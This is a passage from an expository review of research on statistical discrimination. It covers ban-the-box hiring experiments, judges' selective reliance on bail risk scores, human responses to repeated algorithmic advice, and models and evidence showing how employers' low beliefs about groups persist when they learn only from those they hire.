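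Employers that asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without one, according to an earlier draft, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016). White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws removed the question and 43% more afterwards. After subtracting the change at employers that had never asked, which the laws did not affect, the gap grew by an estimated 4 percentage points or so, when the overall callback rate was just under 12%. Black applicants without convictions received fewer callbacks after the laws, and white applicants with convictions received more.

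The growth of the gap after the law points to employers' beliefs about who has a criminal record, because an employer who simply disliked black applicants had the same reason to reject them before the law. Employers guessed from race once applications no longer asked about criminal records.

Employers' guesses also seem to have been far off. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black people in the US have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else, a difference of 19 percentage points. A conviction reduced an applicant's chance of a callback by 5.2 points. If employers had known the true rates and reduced callbacks in proportion to the chance of a conviction, removing the box would have added about 1 point to the racial gap (19% of 5.2). For the gap to grow by 4 points, employers would have had to believe that conviction rates differed by about 77 points. This calculation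 is rough because the rates are for the whole population, not young men applying for entry-level jobs, and because employers may reject everyone above a certain perceived risk. But it shows why Agan and Starr concluded that employers exaggerated the real difference.

The employers also used only some of the available clues. Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED (an alternative to a high school diploma) or a one-year gap in employment, either of which an employer might take as a hint of a criminal record. Neither had a significant effect on callbacks.

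Agan and Starr could randomly assign names and convictions, but not the laws, so their estimate depends on unaffected employers being a fair comparison. They also measured callbacks rather than jobs. The 2016 draft describes early studies of public-sector laws with conflicting results on employment. Doleac and Hansen found that fewer black men had jobs after the laws, while Shoag and Veuger, using a different national survey, found that more did. Evidence from giving employers more information, the opposite change, supports the belief explanation. Autor and Scarborough studied a retail chain that introduced a personality test on which black applicants scored lower. The test did not reduce black applicants' chances of being hired, which suggests that managers had already been assuming such a difference.

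### Risk scores and the defendant's race

People may treat two defendants with the same risk score differently because they had different beliefs about them before seeing it. They may also give the same advice more weight for one group than for another, which is called *selective reliance*. Showing people a score can narrow a gap caused by different prior beliefs, but it can create a gap if they rely on it selectively. Suppose a judge initially puts a white defendant's risk at 30% and a black defendant's at 50%, and a tool then gives both a score of 20%. If the judge moves halfway to the score in both cases, the estimates become 25% and 35%, and the gap halves. Now suppose the judge starts at 40% for both, accepts the score fully for the white defendant and moves only halfway for the black defendant. The estimates become 20% and 30%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

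Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something closer to the second pattern in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an online experiment in which lay people predicted defendants' behaviour. Seeing a risk assessment led participants to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Someone who gave the assessment equal weight for both groups would have had no reason to follow it more readily when it raised predictions for black defendants or lowered them for white defendants.

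Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025). Until June 2011, judges could see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but received no advice on how to respond. From then on, when the risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail. The scoring formula stayed the same, so judges who already used the scores learned nothing new about any defendant from the recommendation. If they changed their decisions only when their beliefs about a defendant changed, they should have ignored it.

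Judges responded strongly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2024) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change, and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had not looked at the scores before. In a revised version, Albright (2025) estimated that judges had already consulted the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to know that these defendants were low risk.

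Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a defendant they release commits a crime. This is also the mechanism in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Even so, the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. The share would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Release is a different measure from lenient bail, because a defendant who pays money bail also goes free.

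Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical scores. Albright's slides summarize this finding as judges departing from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants. The 2024 paper attributes the result mainly to differences between judges, rather than to individual judges treating the two groups differently. Judges who heard cases from populations with more black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

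Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to 30% of white defendants and 30% of black defendants. One judge, who hears 80 white defendants and 20 black ones, raises the rate to 50% for both groups. The other, who hears 20 white defendants and 80 black ones, keeps it at 30%. Across the two courts, 46% of white defendants and 34% of black defendants now get lenient bail, a gap of 12 points, although neither judge treats the groups differently.

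Judges' beliefs about risk could also have widened the gap. If a judge puts a white defendant's risk at 30% and a black defendant's at 50%, a recommendation that raises the highest risk the judge will accept from 25% to 40% benefits only the white defendant. But this would happen within a single judge's cases, and most of the difference in Kentucky was between judges. The evidence therefore fits selective reliance better, with reliance varying mostly between courts. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from following a recommendation.

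Albright notes that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also found that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than black defendants with the same score. This finding alone does not distinguish between the two explanations. A judge who expects black defendants to reoffend more, and sees a score that ignores race, will treat them more harshly at every score. A judge who trusts low scores only when the defendant is white will also treat black defendants more harshly. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without the score.

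Departing from a score isn't always a mistake, since judges may have information the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and they appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less strongly to very noticeable events. An ideal reasoner with a mistaken prior isn't an especially good model of either group. Such a reasoner would still benefit from good private information, and most of the judges studied apparently did not.

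### Repeated advice

In principle, a user who sees many predictions and outcomes can learn how much to trust a tool, and then give it about the right weight. Gillis and colleagues planned to compare each participant's first four guesses with their last four, but twelve guesses is a short history compared with the years a judge or hiring manager may spend using the same tool.

Frequent advice can also lose its influence. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release. Each person judged 50 real cases and gave an estimate before seeing any advice. Participants who then received the algorithm's estimate every time accepted it in about 31% of cases. Those who received it only in some cases, chosen at random, accepted it in 68%. The algorithm was equally accurate in both conditions,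 so accuracy can't explain the difference. Noti and Chen had expected that people might start to discount advice that is always there. Participants may instead have taken occasional advice as a sign that it was especially important in those cases, which would be a reasonable inference but a wrong one here, since the cases were chosen at random.

Participants made more accurate predictions with constant advice than with none, scoring 0.770 rather than 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. But Noti and Chen's measure of disparity in how participants classified defendants also rose, from 0.094 without advice to 0.152 with constant advice. With advice at random times, it was 0.102. They give no margin of error for these disparities, so the increase is only suggestive.

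Most trials would miss changes in reliance over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed the effects of repeated use. They separate the effect of first receiving assistance from a *habituation effect*, which is the difference between someone who has had assistance all along and someone who has just received it. Suppose doctors make the right decision 60% of the time without a tool, 70% the first time they use it and 65% after months of use. The immediate effect is 10 points, the habituation effect is minus 5, and the lasting benefit is 5. A trial that randomly turns the tool on or off for each of a doctor's patients can get these effects wrong, because using the tool may also change the decisions the doctor makes without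 it. A short trial would also miss doctors coming to rely on the tool more for some groups of patients than for others, if that happened.

Wang and Baiocchi cite earlier experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people trust it less later. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did not find this effect. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Their attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey beforehand, predicted their behaviour much better. Sceptics caught more errors than people with a more favourable view of AI and were more accurate overall.

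The sceptics had an advantage, however, because four of the last seven suggestions were wrong. With a more reliable AI, their habit of rejecting suggestions would have hurt their performance more. Participants may still have been updating their beliefs even though the first three suggestions had no effect, because three observations would change little if people already had firm opinions about AI. Participants also had to spot the errors themselves. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Some of those who began with three wrong suggestions may not have noticed that the suggestions were wrong.

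## How learning only from accepted people preserves low beliefs

Experience could correct a manager's mistaken belief about a group without any software, but a manager who thinks too poorly of the group to hire from it never gets that experience. Beliefs that are too low therefore last much longer than beliefs that are too high.

### One manager's experience

Suppose a manager regularly fills the same job. The manager estimates how well group B applicants with a certain file perform, and compares that estimate with the value of an alternative, such as a temporary worker from an agency. If the estimate is higher, the manager hires a B applicant and sees that person's performance rating a year later. If it is lower, the manager hires the temporary worker and learns nothing about group B. The manager includes any new rating in the usual weighted average of prior and data, and uses the resulting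 estimate for the next decision.

Suppose people with this file truly average 52 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and an agency worker is worth 50, so hiring from either group is the right decision. The manager gives the prior as much weight as four ratings, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 5. If the manager initially expects 51 from group B and hires someone who gets a rating of x, the new estimate is (4 × 51 + x)/5. This is below 50 if x is below 46, which happens with probability 0.27. A manager who thinks only about the next hire will then stop hiring from group B. If the rating was 40, the estimate will stay at 48.8 because the manager gets no more ratings from group B.

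| Initial estimate for group B | Stops if the first rating is below | Chance of stopping after one hire | Chance of ever stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 38 | 0.08 | about 0.49 |
| 52 | 42 | 0.16 | about 0.57 |
| 51 | 46 | 0.27 | about 0.66 |
| 49 | never hires | – | – |

A manager who expects 53 from group A and 49 from group B will hire only from A, even though the groups are equally good.

A belief that is much too high does not last. A manager who expects group B's ratings to average 60 keeps hiring from the group, and after 36 ratings that average 52, the estimate falls to 52.8. The same 36 ratings would raise an initial estimate of 45 to 51.3, which is enough to justify hiring, but a manager who starts at 45 never collects them because they don't hire anyone from group B.

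The last column of the table shows that even among managers who begin at 53, which is above the truth, about half eventually stop hiring from group B because of a run of poor ratings. A run of good ratings has a less lasting effect, because the manager keeps hiring and later ratings bring the estimate back down. Of the managers who start with exactly the right estimate, 57% end up permanently below 50, the rest approach 52, and none ends up too optimistic. Their average belief therefore becomes too low, even though they all started with the truth and updated correctly.

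The error is most likely to persist when the manager loses little from it. If the true average were 60 instead of 52, the manager who expects 51 would have only a 0.08 probability of stopping after the first hire. In the original example, the manager who gives up on group B loses 2 points per hire, which is easy to overlook, though a rejected applicant loses the job.

A more patient manager might hire a B applicant partly to learn how B applicants turn out, which is called *exploration*. A manager who expects 49 loses an expected 1 point on one trial hire. But the trial may go well enough to raise the estimate above 50, and the manager expects this possibility to add about 0.48 points for every later position, so the trial is worthwhile if there are at least three more positions to fill. For a manager who expects 47, the expected loss is 3 points and the expected gain is only 0.09 points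 per later position, so the trial is worthwhile only if there are more than 30 positions to fill. Exploration therefore lowers the estimate at which a manager stops hiring B applicants, but a manager with a low enough estimate still stops. A manager who rarely hires, or who expects to change jobs soon, has little reason to explore.

### A market of employers who learn by hiring

One manager's low opinion may do little harm if group B applicants can find equally good jobs elsewhere. *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (Lepage, 2020) models a whole market of employers who learn in this way. The two groups can be equally productive. Employers know group A's average productivity but are unsure of group B's, and their initial estimates for group B are right on average. In each period, every employer hires one new worker from either group and sees how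 productive that worker is, but doesn't see other employers' results. Employers care about long-run profit, so they hire from group B to learn about the group when they expect the information to be worth the cost.

Each employer faces a one-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with known payoffs and a machine with unknown payoffs, and learns about the machine only by playing it. The best strategy is to play the machine until the results are bad enough, then stop. For the employer, the safe option is hiring a worker from group A.

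An employer's willingness to pay for a B worker, relative to an A worker, is

λ = V − (μ − m)

where μ is group A's average, m is the employer's current estimate for group B, and V is the value of what the employer would learn from one more B hire. V is greatest when m equals μ, because new information is then most likely to change later decisions. It shrinks towards zero as the employer gains experience with the group. If w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> are the two groups' wages, the employer hires from group B when λ is at least w<sub>B</sub> − w<sub>A</sub>. For example, an employer who thinks Bs are 3 points less productive, and values the information at 1 point, will hire a B only if Bs cost at least 2 points less.

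Wages adjust until every worker has a job. If a quarter of workers belong to group B, the wage difference between the groups settles at the level where a quarter of employers want to hire from group B. The least enthusiastic employer in that quarter, called the marginal employer, is indifferent between the groups. This employer's opinion sets the wage for all B workers, even those whose own employers think much better of them.

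Over time, employers who keep hiring from group B learn its true average and have nothing left to learn, so their λ approaches zero. Since they still choose Bs, Bs cannot cost more than As. The remaining employers prefer As even at these wages, so their λ cannot be above zero. V is never negative, so their estimate m must be below μ. The share of employers who permanently underestimate group B therefore equals group A's share of the workforce, which is 75% in this example.

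That percentage follows from the assumption that each employer hires one worker at a time, so only a quarter of employers can be hiring Bs and learning about them. It is not a forecast of how common such beliefs are, and it doesn't measure how large the errors are. The more general result is that low opinions can become widespread without any initial bias or mistake in reasoning.

Group B's wage also falls below its productivity. In every period, some employers near the margin are disappointed by a B hire and switch to group A. Group B's wage falls to attract replacements, then settles at a constant level below group A's wage. If group B makes up a larger share of the workforce, fewer employers end up wrong about the group, but its wage is lower because more Bs have to find jobs with employers who are less enthusiastic about hiring them.

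Aigner and Cain would expect competition to remove such a gap. Lepage models competition by making employers who underrate group B more likely to leave the market. In simulations with 10,000 employers and 10,000 workers over 1,000 periods, 2% of employers left in each period. A wage gap persisted even when biased employers were twice as likely to leave, because some new employers also had bad luck and became biased. The gap was larger when new employers adopted the average opinion of existing ones. Only very high turnover would eliminate it, by supplying enough unbiased new employers to hire all the group B workers.

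This answers only part of the objection, because well-informed employers in the model cannot grow. If they could expand until they employed everyone in group B, a well-informed employer would set the wage and the gap would close. Lepage replies that large employers affect the wage in this way only if they hire the whole group, and estimates that firms with fewer than 25 workers employed about 17% of black workers in the US in 1998. That makes it unlikely that large firms would hire the whole group, but it doesn't rule out that they could narrow the gap substantially. The beliefs are harder to remove than the gap, because even if every B worker had a well-informed employer, the other employers would still have no experience that could change their minds.

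In the *Online Appendix for "Experience-based Discrimination"*, Lepage notes that the model's result does not depend on employers being certain about group A. If employers start out equally unsure about both groups and group B is a minority, most will gain more experience with As and end up less sure about Bs than about As. Adding a test before hiring does not help much either, because employers can still develop a lower opinion of Bs than of As with the same score.

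Information from outside an employer's own hiring has mixed effects. If employers regularly receive unbiased reports about group B, low beliefs fade slowly instead of lasting forever. But employers who can learn from others have less reason to try hiring a B worker themselves, and most of the people they might ask may be biased. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that a minority group can remain permanently underrated even when firms share their hiring data. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024), the published version of the model, adds an experiment that supports the model's main predictions.

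### Jobs that reveal failures and jobs that reveal successes

Lepage's employers revise their opinion of a whole group after each hire. Employers also learn about the particular people they hire, and this can turn a tiny difference in beliefs into a large difference in careers. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on whether a job mainly reveals failures or successes.

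The simplest model has one employer, one job and two workers, a and b. Each worker is either capable or not, and nobody knows which. The employer thinks worker a is slightly more likely to be capable, so tries worker a first. In a *breakdown* job, incapable workers occasionally make a serious, visible mistake and capable workers never do. In a *breakthrough* job, capable workers occasionally have a major success and incapable workers never do.

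In a breakdown job, every day without a mistake makes the employer more confident in a. Worker b gets a chance only if a turns out to be incapable, and only after a has made a mistake. Let p be the probability that a worker is capable, λ the rate at which incapable workers make mistakes, and r the rate at which people discount the future. When the two workers are almost equally likely to be capable, b's expected lifetime earnings as a fraction of a's are approximately

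(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

The first factor is the chance that a is incapable. The second discounts b's earnings for the time spent waiting for a's mistake. If half of workers are capable, incapable ones make a serious mistake every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and the discount rate is 5% a year, the fraction is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Worker b can then expect only 40% of a's lifetime earnings, however small the initial difference in the employer's beliefs. Even if the employer could detect incapable workers immediately, the fraction would rise only to 0.5. If 90% of workers are capable, the fraction falls to 0.08, because b will probably never replace a.

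In a breakthrough job, time without a success counts against a. The employer's estimate for a drifts down until it reaches the estimate for b, and from then on the employer divides the work equally between them. Worker a's head start lasts for

t* = (1/λ) × ln[ p<sub>a</sub>(1 − p<sub>b</sub>) / ((1 − p<sub>a</sub>) p<sub>b</sub>) ]

where λ is now the rate at which capable workers succeed. With λ again at 0.2 and probabilities of 51% and 50%, this is about ten weeks. Worker a has about a 2% chance of a breakthrough in that time, which would secure the job for good. So the two workers have almost the same prospects. If the employer instead puts the probabilities at 60% and 50%, the head start lasts two years and a has a 20% chance of securing the job. A job that reveals successes corrects small differences in belief, but large ones still matter.

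These results also apply when the employer is wrong about the difference. If the two workers are equally likely to be capable but the employer rates b slightly lower, then in a breakdown job b still waits until a makes a mistake. The employer loses nothing, because a is as good a choice as b, and so has no competitive reason to reconsider. Onuchic (2022) similarly points out in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that in the original model, where b is slightly less likely to be capable, the pattern hurts b but is not inefficient, given how the employer learns. Lepage's biased employers, by contrast, pay more than they need to for equally good workers.

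Bardhi and colleagues connect the two cases to an older distinction between guardian jobs and star jobs. Airline pilots, prison guards and surgeons in routine practice are guardians, whose employers mostly want to avoid rare disasters. Athletes, salespeople in high-stakes markets and some academic researchers can be stars, for whom one success can make a career. Many jobs reveal both failures and successes. In these jobs, a small initial difference fades if successes by capable workers arrive faster than failures by incapable ones, and grows if the failures arrive faster.

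Better screening before hiring gives b only limited help if the results are coarse. With a pass-or-fail interview, b goes first only when b passes and a fails. Even if the interview is nearly perfect, this happens at most a quarter of the time, because two equally capable workers usually get the same result, and the employer's slight preference for a then puts a first. Fine-grained scores rarely tie, so a precise enough score can raise b's chance of going first to nearly one half.

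Flexible pay doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a market has as many group A workers as jobs, and the same number of group B workers. Half of each group is capable. A capable worker produces $60 an hour and an incapable one produces nothing. Employers very slightly prefer A workers, so they hire all of them first. If half of the incapable A workers make a serious mistake in the first year and lose their jobs, two-thirds of those who remain are capable. Employers now expect $40 an hour from each of them and $30 from an untried B worker, so the remaining A workers can earn $10 an hour more, up from a difference of almost nothing a year earlier. B workers could offer to work for less at the start to get a chance to prove themselves, but A workers have the same incentive and would match the offer.

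When more workers compete for each job, group B waits longer, and in breakdown jobs the gap grows. Bardhi and colleagues cite several patterns that fit the model, including Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo's finding that racial wage gaps among high school graduates start small and widen with experience. Unequal training or promotion could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism. Comparing occupations by how visible their failures and successes are, as Bardhi and colleagues propose, would be a better test.

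### Beliefs that workers make true

So far, we have assumed that workers' abilities are fixed and that a low belief about them could simply be wrong. But workers may also respond to what employers expect. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) developed Kenneth Arrow's idea of a self-fulfilling expectation into a model of promotion.

In the model, employers decide whether to assign each worker to a demanding, better-paid job. Only workers who have paid for training can do it well. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test. They set a stricter standard for a group if they believe fewer of its members have trained. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

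In a simple numerical example, promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between zero and $10,000 in both groups. Among trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses three times as much from promoting an untrained worker as it gains from promoting a trained one, so employers promote anyone who is at least 75% likely to have trained.

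Suppose employers believe that 80% of group A have trained. A member of group A with an unclear result is then 92% likely to have trained, so employers promote everyone in the group who doesn't fail. Training raises a member's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and that increase is worth $8,000. Training costs less than $8,000 for 80% of the group, so those members train.

Suppose employers also believe that only 40% of group B have trained. A member of group B with an unclear result is 67% likely to have trained, which isn't enough for a promotion, so employers promote only the Bs who pass. Training raises a B's chance of promotion from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so 40% of Bs train. Employers promote 84% of As and 16% of Bs. Their beliefs about both groups are exactly right, although the groups started out identical.

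In general, a belief that a share π of a group has trained confirms itself if

π = G(β(s(π)))

Here s(π) is the standard employers set when they hold belief π, β(s) is the expected benefit of training for a worker who faces that standard, and G is the share of workers whose training costs less than that benefit. A stereotype can persist when this equation has more than one solution, because employers can then hold a different accurate belief about each group. In the example, any shared belief above 50% leads to a trained share of 80%, and any positive belief below 50% leads to 40%.

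### Self-sustaining and self-confirming beliefs

Lepage calls the low beliefs in the employer-learning model self-sustained, which means they last because they keep the employer from collecting evidence against them. Lepage contrasts these with self-confirmed beliefs, which last because they change workers' behaviour in a way that makes the evidence support them.

The distinction determines whether better data would correct employers' beliefs. In Lepage's model, employers who had given up on group B would see that they were wrong if someone showed them the performance of a large random sample of its workers. In the promotion example, employers already have test results for everyone. They see 16% of Bs pass, as expected if 40% have trained and 40% of those pass, so more data of the same kind would only make them more confident.

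Employers are right about group B as a whole and hold it to a stricter standard, but an observer who saw only promoted workers might conclude that employers underestimate the group. Every B who gets the demanding job has trained, because untrained workers never pass the test. Among promoted As, about 5% have not trained.

A single employer also has more power over a self-sustaining belief in Lepage's model than in Coate and Loury's. One of Lepage's employers could correct a low opinion of B workers by hiring enough of them. In Coate and Loury's model, an employer who lowered the standard for Bs would promote more untrained workers and have almost no effect on how many Bs trained, because a worker is unlikely to end up with that particular employer. Employers would therefore have to change together. Coate and Loury show that both employers and B workers would be better off if they moved to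 the belief under which a larger share of Bs train.

Employers in such a market see a real difference in skill and could easily attribute it to something inherent in the group, when it exists only because of how employers treat that group. Coate and Loury point out that the stereotype doesn't depend on this misunderstanding, since an employer who understood the whole process would still face a group with less training. But the misunderstanding may make employers less willing to consider changing the standard.

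Coate and Loury assume that all employers share the same belief, and they don't address what would happen if employers started with different beliefs. Lepage's model suggests that disagreement would weaken the self-confirming process. B workers would tend to end up with employers who know their true average, so they wouldn't necessarily have less reason to train. But if their wages are lower across the market, training may still pay them less, and an initially mistaken belief could become partly true.

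Early advantages can affect training in a similar way. Bardhi and colleagues extend their model to let workers invest in their skills before they start work. In a breakdown job, the worker who expects to go first has much more to gain from being capable and so invests more, which gives the employer a reason to put that worker first. When two nearly equal workers end up ranked this way, their expected earnings differ by more than they would if neither could invest. The worker who started behind may instead invest more and overtake the other. The two can also end up equal, but only if the employer randomly chooses whom to try first, with odds that slightly favour the worker who started behind.

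These responses complicate the comparison between the believed gap and the true gap. Suppose that 80% of both groups have trained, but employers come to believe that only 45% of group B have. They believe there is a gap of 35 percentage points when there is none. They stop promoting Bs with unclear results, and in the next generation only 40% of Bs train, so the true gap is now 40 points. An auditor who arrived then would find that employers underestimated the gap, although their earlier mistake had created it.

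## Evidence from employers and hiring experiments

If a low opinion of a group lasts because it stops an employer from hiring the group's members, a bad early hire should affect the employer's later choices for longer than a good one. Real employers may not behave this way, since they may give little weight to a single bad hire, learn about the group from colleagues, or judge applicants individually and hardly think about groups. Researchers have looked for this difference in paid online games, where they can ask people what they believe, and in the personnel records of a large retailer, which show only whom managers hired.

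### An artificial labour market

Lepage tested the employer-learning model on US adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Workers solved puzzles by finding the two letters that differed between two squares of letters. Employers hired one worker in each of 15 periods and earned 4.4 cents for every puzzle the worker solved in five randomly chosen periods. Group A workers solved nine puzzles on average. In most versions of the game, employers estimated group B's average before hiring anyone and again after each group B hire. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a small bonus.

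The 1,299 employers each played one of seven versions:

| Version | Employers | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 297 | Choice between group A (150 workers) and group B (50 workers) |
| Control | 135 | Could hire only from group B |
| Exploration | 148 | Baseline plus a bonus of about 9 cents for each B hire |
| Equal | 152 | 50 workers in each group |
| Information | 138 | From period 10, saw the average output of five B workers whom other employers had hired |
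| Gender | 239 | Choice between men and women, with women in the minority |
| Elicitation | 190 | Stated their beliefs only at the end |

Employers in the baseline version hired from group B in an average of 8 of the 15 periods, but 31 of the 297 employers never did, and about 30% did so four times or fewer. Luck with individual workers affected these choices. After hiring a B worker who solved more than nine puzzles, employers made 0.73 more B hires in the rest of the game than they did after hiring other B workers. After hiring one who solved fewer than nine, they made 0.62 fewer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average number of later B hires, which was 5.1. The effect was weaker for employers who had already hired more B workers.

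A good B hire raised the employer's final estimate of the group by 0.56 puzzles, and a bad one lowered it by the same amount. Most hires solved either more or fewer than nine puzzles, so the two figures largely measure the same difference between good and bad hires, and their symmetry isn't evidence against the model.

The control version is more informative because its employers kept seeing new B workers whatever happened. After a bad hire, their final estimate fell by 0.41 puzzles less than in the baseline version, so about three-quarters of the effect depended on employers being free to avoid the group afterwards. The effects of first hires were also asymmetric, as predicted. Employers whose first B hire was bad ended the game about 0.7 puzzles further from the truth, while those whose first B hire was good ended, if anything, slightly closer.

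With the exploration bonus, worth the same as two extra puzzles, a bad hire no longer reduced later hiring from group B. When the two groups were the same size, a bad first hire had almost no effect on the accuracy of final beliefs, which is harder to explain. Employers could choose either group in every period in both versions, so the size of the groups gave them no obvious reason to learn differently. The estimated difference between the versions is imprecise and may be chance, but people may also react more strongly to a group they know is a minority.

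The experiment is better evidence of how attentive people behave than of how common that behaviour is. More than 60% of the people who started as employers gave up at the comprehension questions. Lepage also dropped employers who never changed their stated beliefs or regularly changed them in the wrong direction, which removed some of the people least likely to learn from experience. The remaining employers tended to change their beliefs more than an ideal reasoner would. They earned about $3 each, and their choices had no consequences outside the game.

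### Managers at a large retailer

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern among managers at a US retailer with more than 4,000 stores, using its records from 2009 to 2016. Department managers there choose their own staff from a shortlist, which the personnel office draws from a common pool of applicants, so people don't apply to a particular manager. They followed 7,615 managers, 88% of them white, from their first hire at the company, along with the 138,323 black and white workers these managers hired.

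Benson and Lepage used how long workers stayed to judge managers' experiences with them, because the records don't include managers' opinions of their staff. Replacing staff is expensive, and workers who stayed longer also sold more in the jobs where the company measured sales. A hire counted as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed in the position for at least a year. The results were similar for black and white workers. Within three months, 21% of black hires and 19% of white hires had quit or lost their jobs, while 9% of black hires and 11% of white hires stayed at least a year.

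Managers whose first black hires left early later hired fewer black workers. The black share of their hires fell by about 14% over their next three rounds of hiring and by about 5% over the three after that. Managers hired about every two months, so the effect lasted 12 to 15 months. A good first experience with black workers had no detectable effect, even in the first three rounds, and first experiences with white workers had no comparable effect.

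After a bad first experience with a black worker, about 33% of managers hired a black worker in the next round, about 15 percentage points fewer than among other managers. Some avoided black applicants for longer. After 12 rounds, or about two and a half years, the share who had hired another black worker at any point was still 5 points lower.

Managers' later experiences also affected their hiring. Benson and Lepage compared each manager's choices with the same manager's usual behaviour. A bad experience with black hires lowered the black share of the next round's hires by 3.5 percentage points, and a good one raised it by 2 points. Both effects had mostly disappeared within three rounds, and only a bad start had a lasting effect.

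This is milder than in the simplest learning model, where a manager who gives up on a group never hires from it again. But retail managers interview each applicant, so a manager with a low opinion of black workers can still hire a strong black applicant, and each such hire provides new evidence. Managers seem to have raised their standards. After a round in which all of a manager's black hires left early, the next black hires were about 6 percentage points less likely to leave early, compared with an average rate of 22%. Benson and Lepage argue that this isn't just a return to normal after bad luck, because they found no similar reversal after good experiences.

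### Other explanations for the managers' choices

A bad experience and a fall in black hiring could have a common cause, such as a store where black workers are harder to keep. Benson and Lepage therefore compared managers within the same store. They found that the performance of black workers in a department before a manager arrived did not predict whom that manager first hired. The effect appeared to persist when managers moved to another store, but only 977 rounds of hiring involved such moves, and the estimate could be due to chance.

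Prejudice is a more serious alternative explanation, but three findings count against it. A prejudiced manager might avoid black applicants and also treat black staff badly enough that they leave, which would link early departures to low black hiring without any learning. Such managers should be slow to hire their first black worker and quick to lose them, but managers who took longer than expected to hire a black worker were no more likely to have a bad first experience. Prejudiced managers should also keep losing black staff, but managers who had lost some were less likely to lose the next ones. Finally, black hiring also fell, though by less, after workers left for reasons outside the manager's control, such as dissatisfaction with pay.

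Referrals could link one hire to the next if workers recommended friends of their own race. Good workers would then bring in more good workers, so the effects of good experiences should last at least as long as those of bad ones, but they faded sooner. Managers at the company also told Benson and Lepage that new hires rarely knew existing staff.

Two further comparisons fit the updating formula, in which people with less certain priors change their beliefs more in response to new data. Among new managers, a bad first experience lowered the black share of all later hires by about 2.1 percentage points. Among managers who had hired at the company before the records began, a bad first experience in the records lowered it by only 0.8 points. The fall over the next three rounds was also larger, at 46% compared with 13%, in areas with relatively few black residents, where managers had probably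 worked with fewer black colleagues. Neither comparison is conclusive, because each difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences alone reduced later black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the effect could be much larger or close to zero. The evidence that individual managers react to a bad start is stronger than the evidence for this company-wide total. The effects of good and bad experiences are also hard to compare in size because the two are defined differently, and a quick exit may be a clearer signal than a long stay. Benson and Lepage's main results held when they instead compared the workers who stayed longest with those who left soonest, relative to what was normal at the company.

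Similarly, Sarsons found that doctors refer fewer patients to female surgeons after a bad experience with one, but don't refer more after a good experience.

### Groups that nobody has reason to avoid

In these studies, a low opinion of a group often begins with one disappointing member. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) shows that a group can also get a poor reputation simply because people are happy with another group.

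They compared people with an algorithm called Thompson sampling, which chooses each option as often as it currently rates that option the best. Suppose members of each of four groups either help you or don't. If the algorithm has seen s successes and f failures from a group, its estimate of the group's success rate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The algorithm's estimate for each group starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success, and rises to 3/4 after a second. In each round, the algorithm draws a random value for each group from that group's range of plausible values, then picks the group with the highest draw. It therefore tries groups with uncertain estimates now and then but usually returns to those that have done well.

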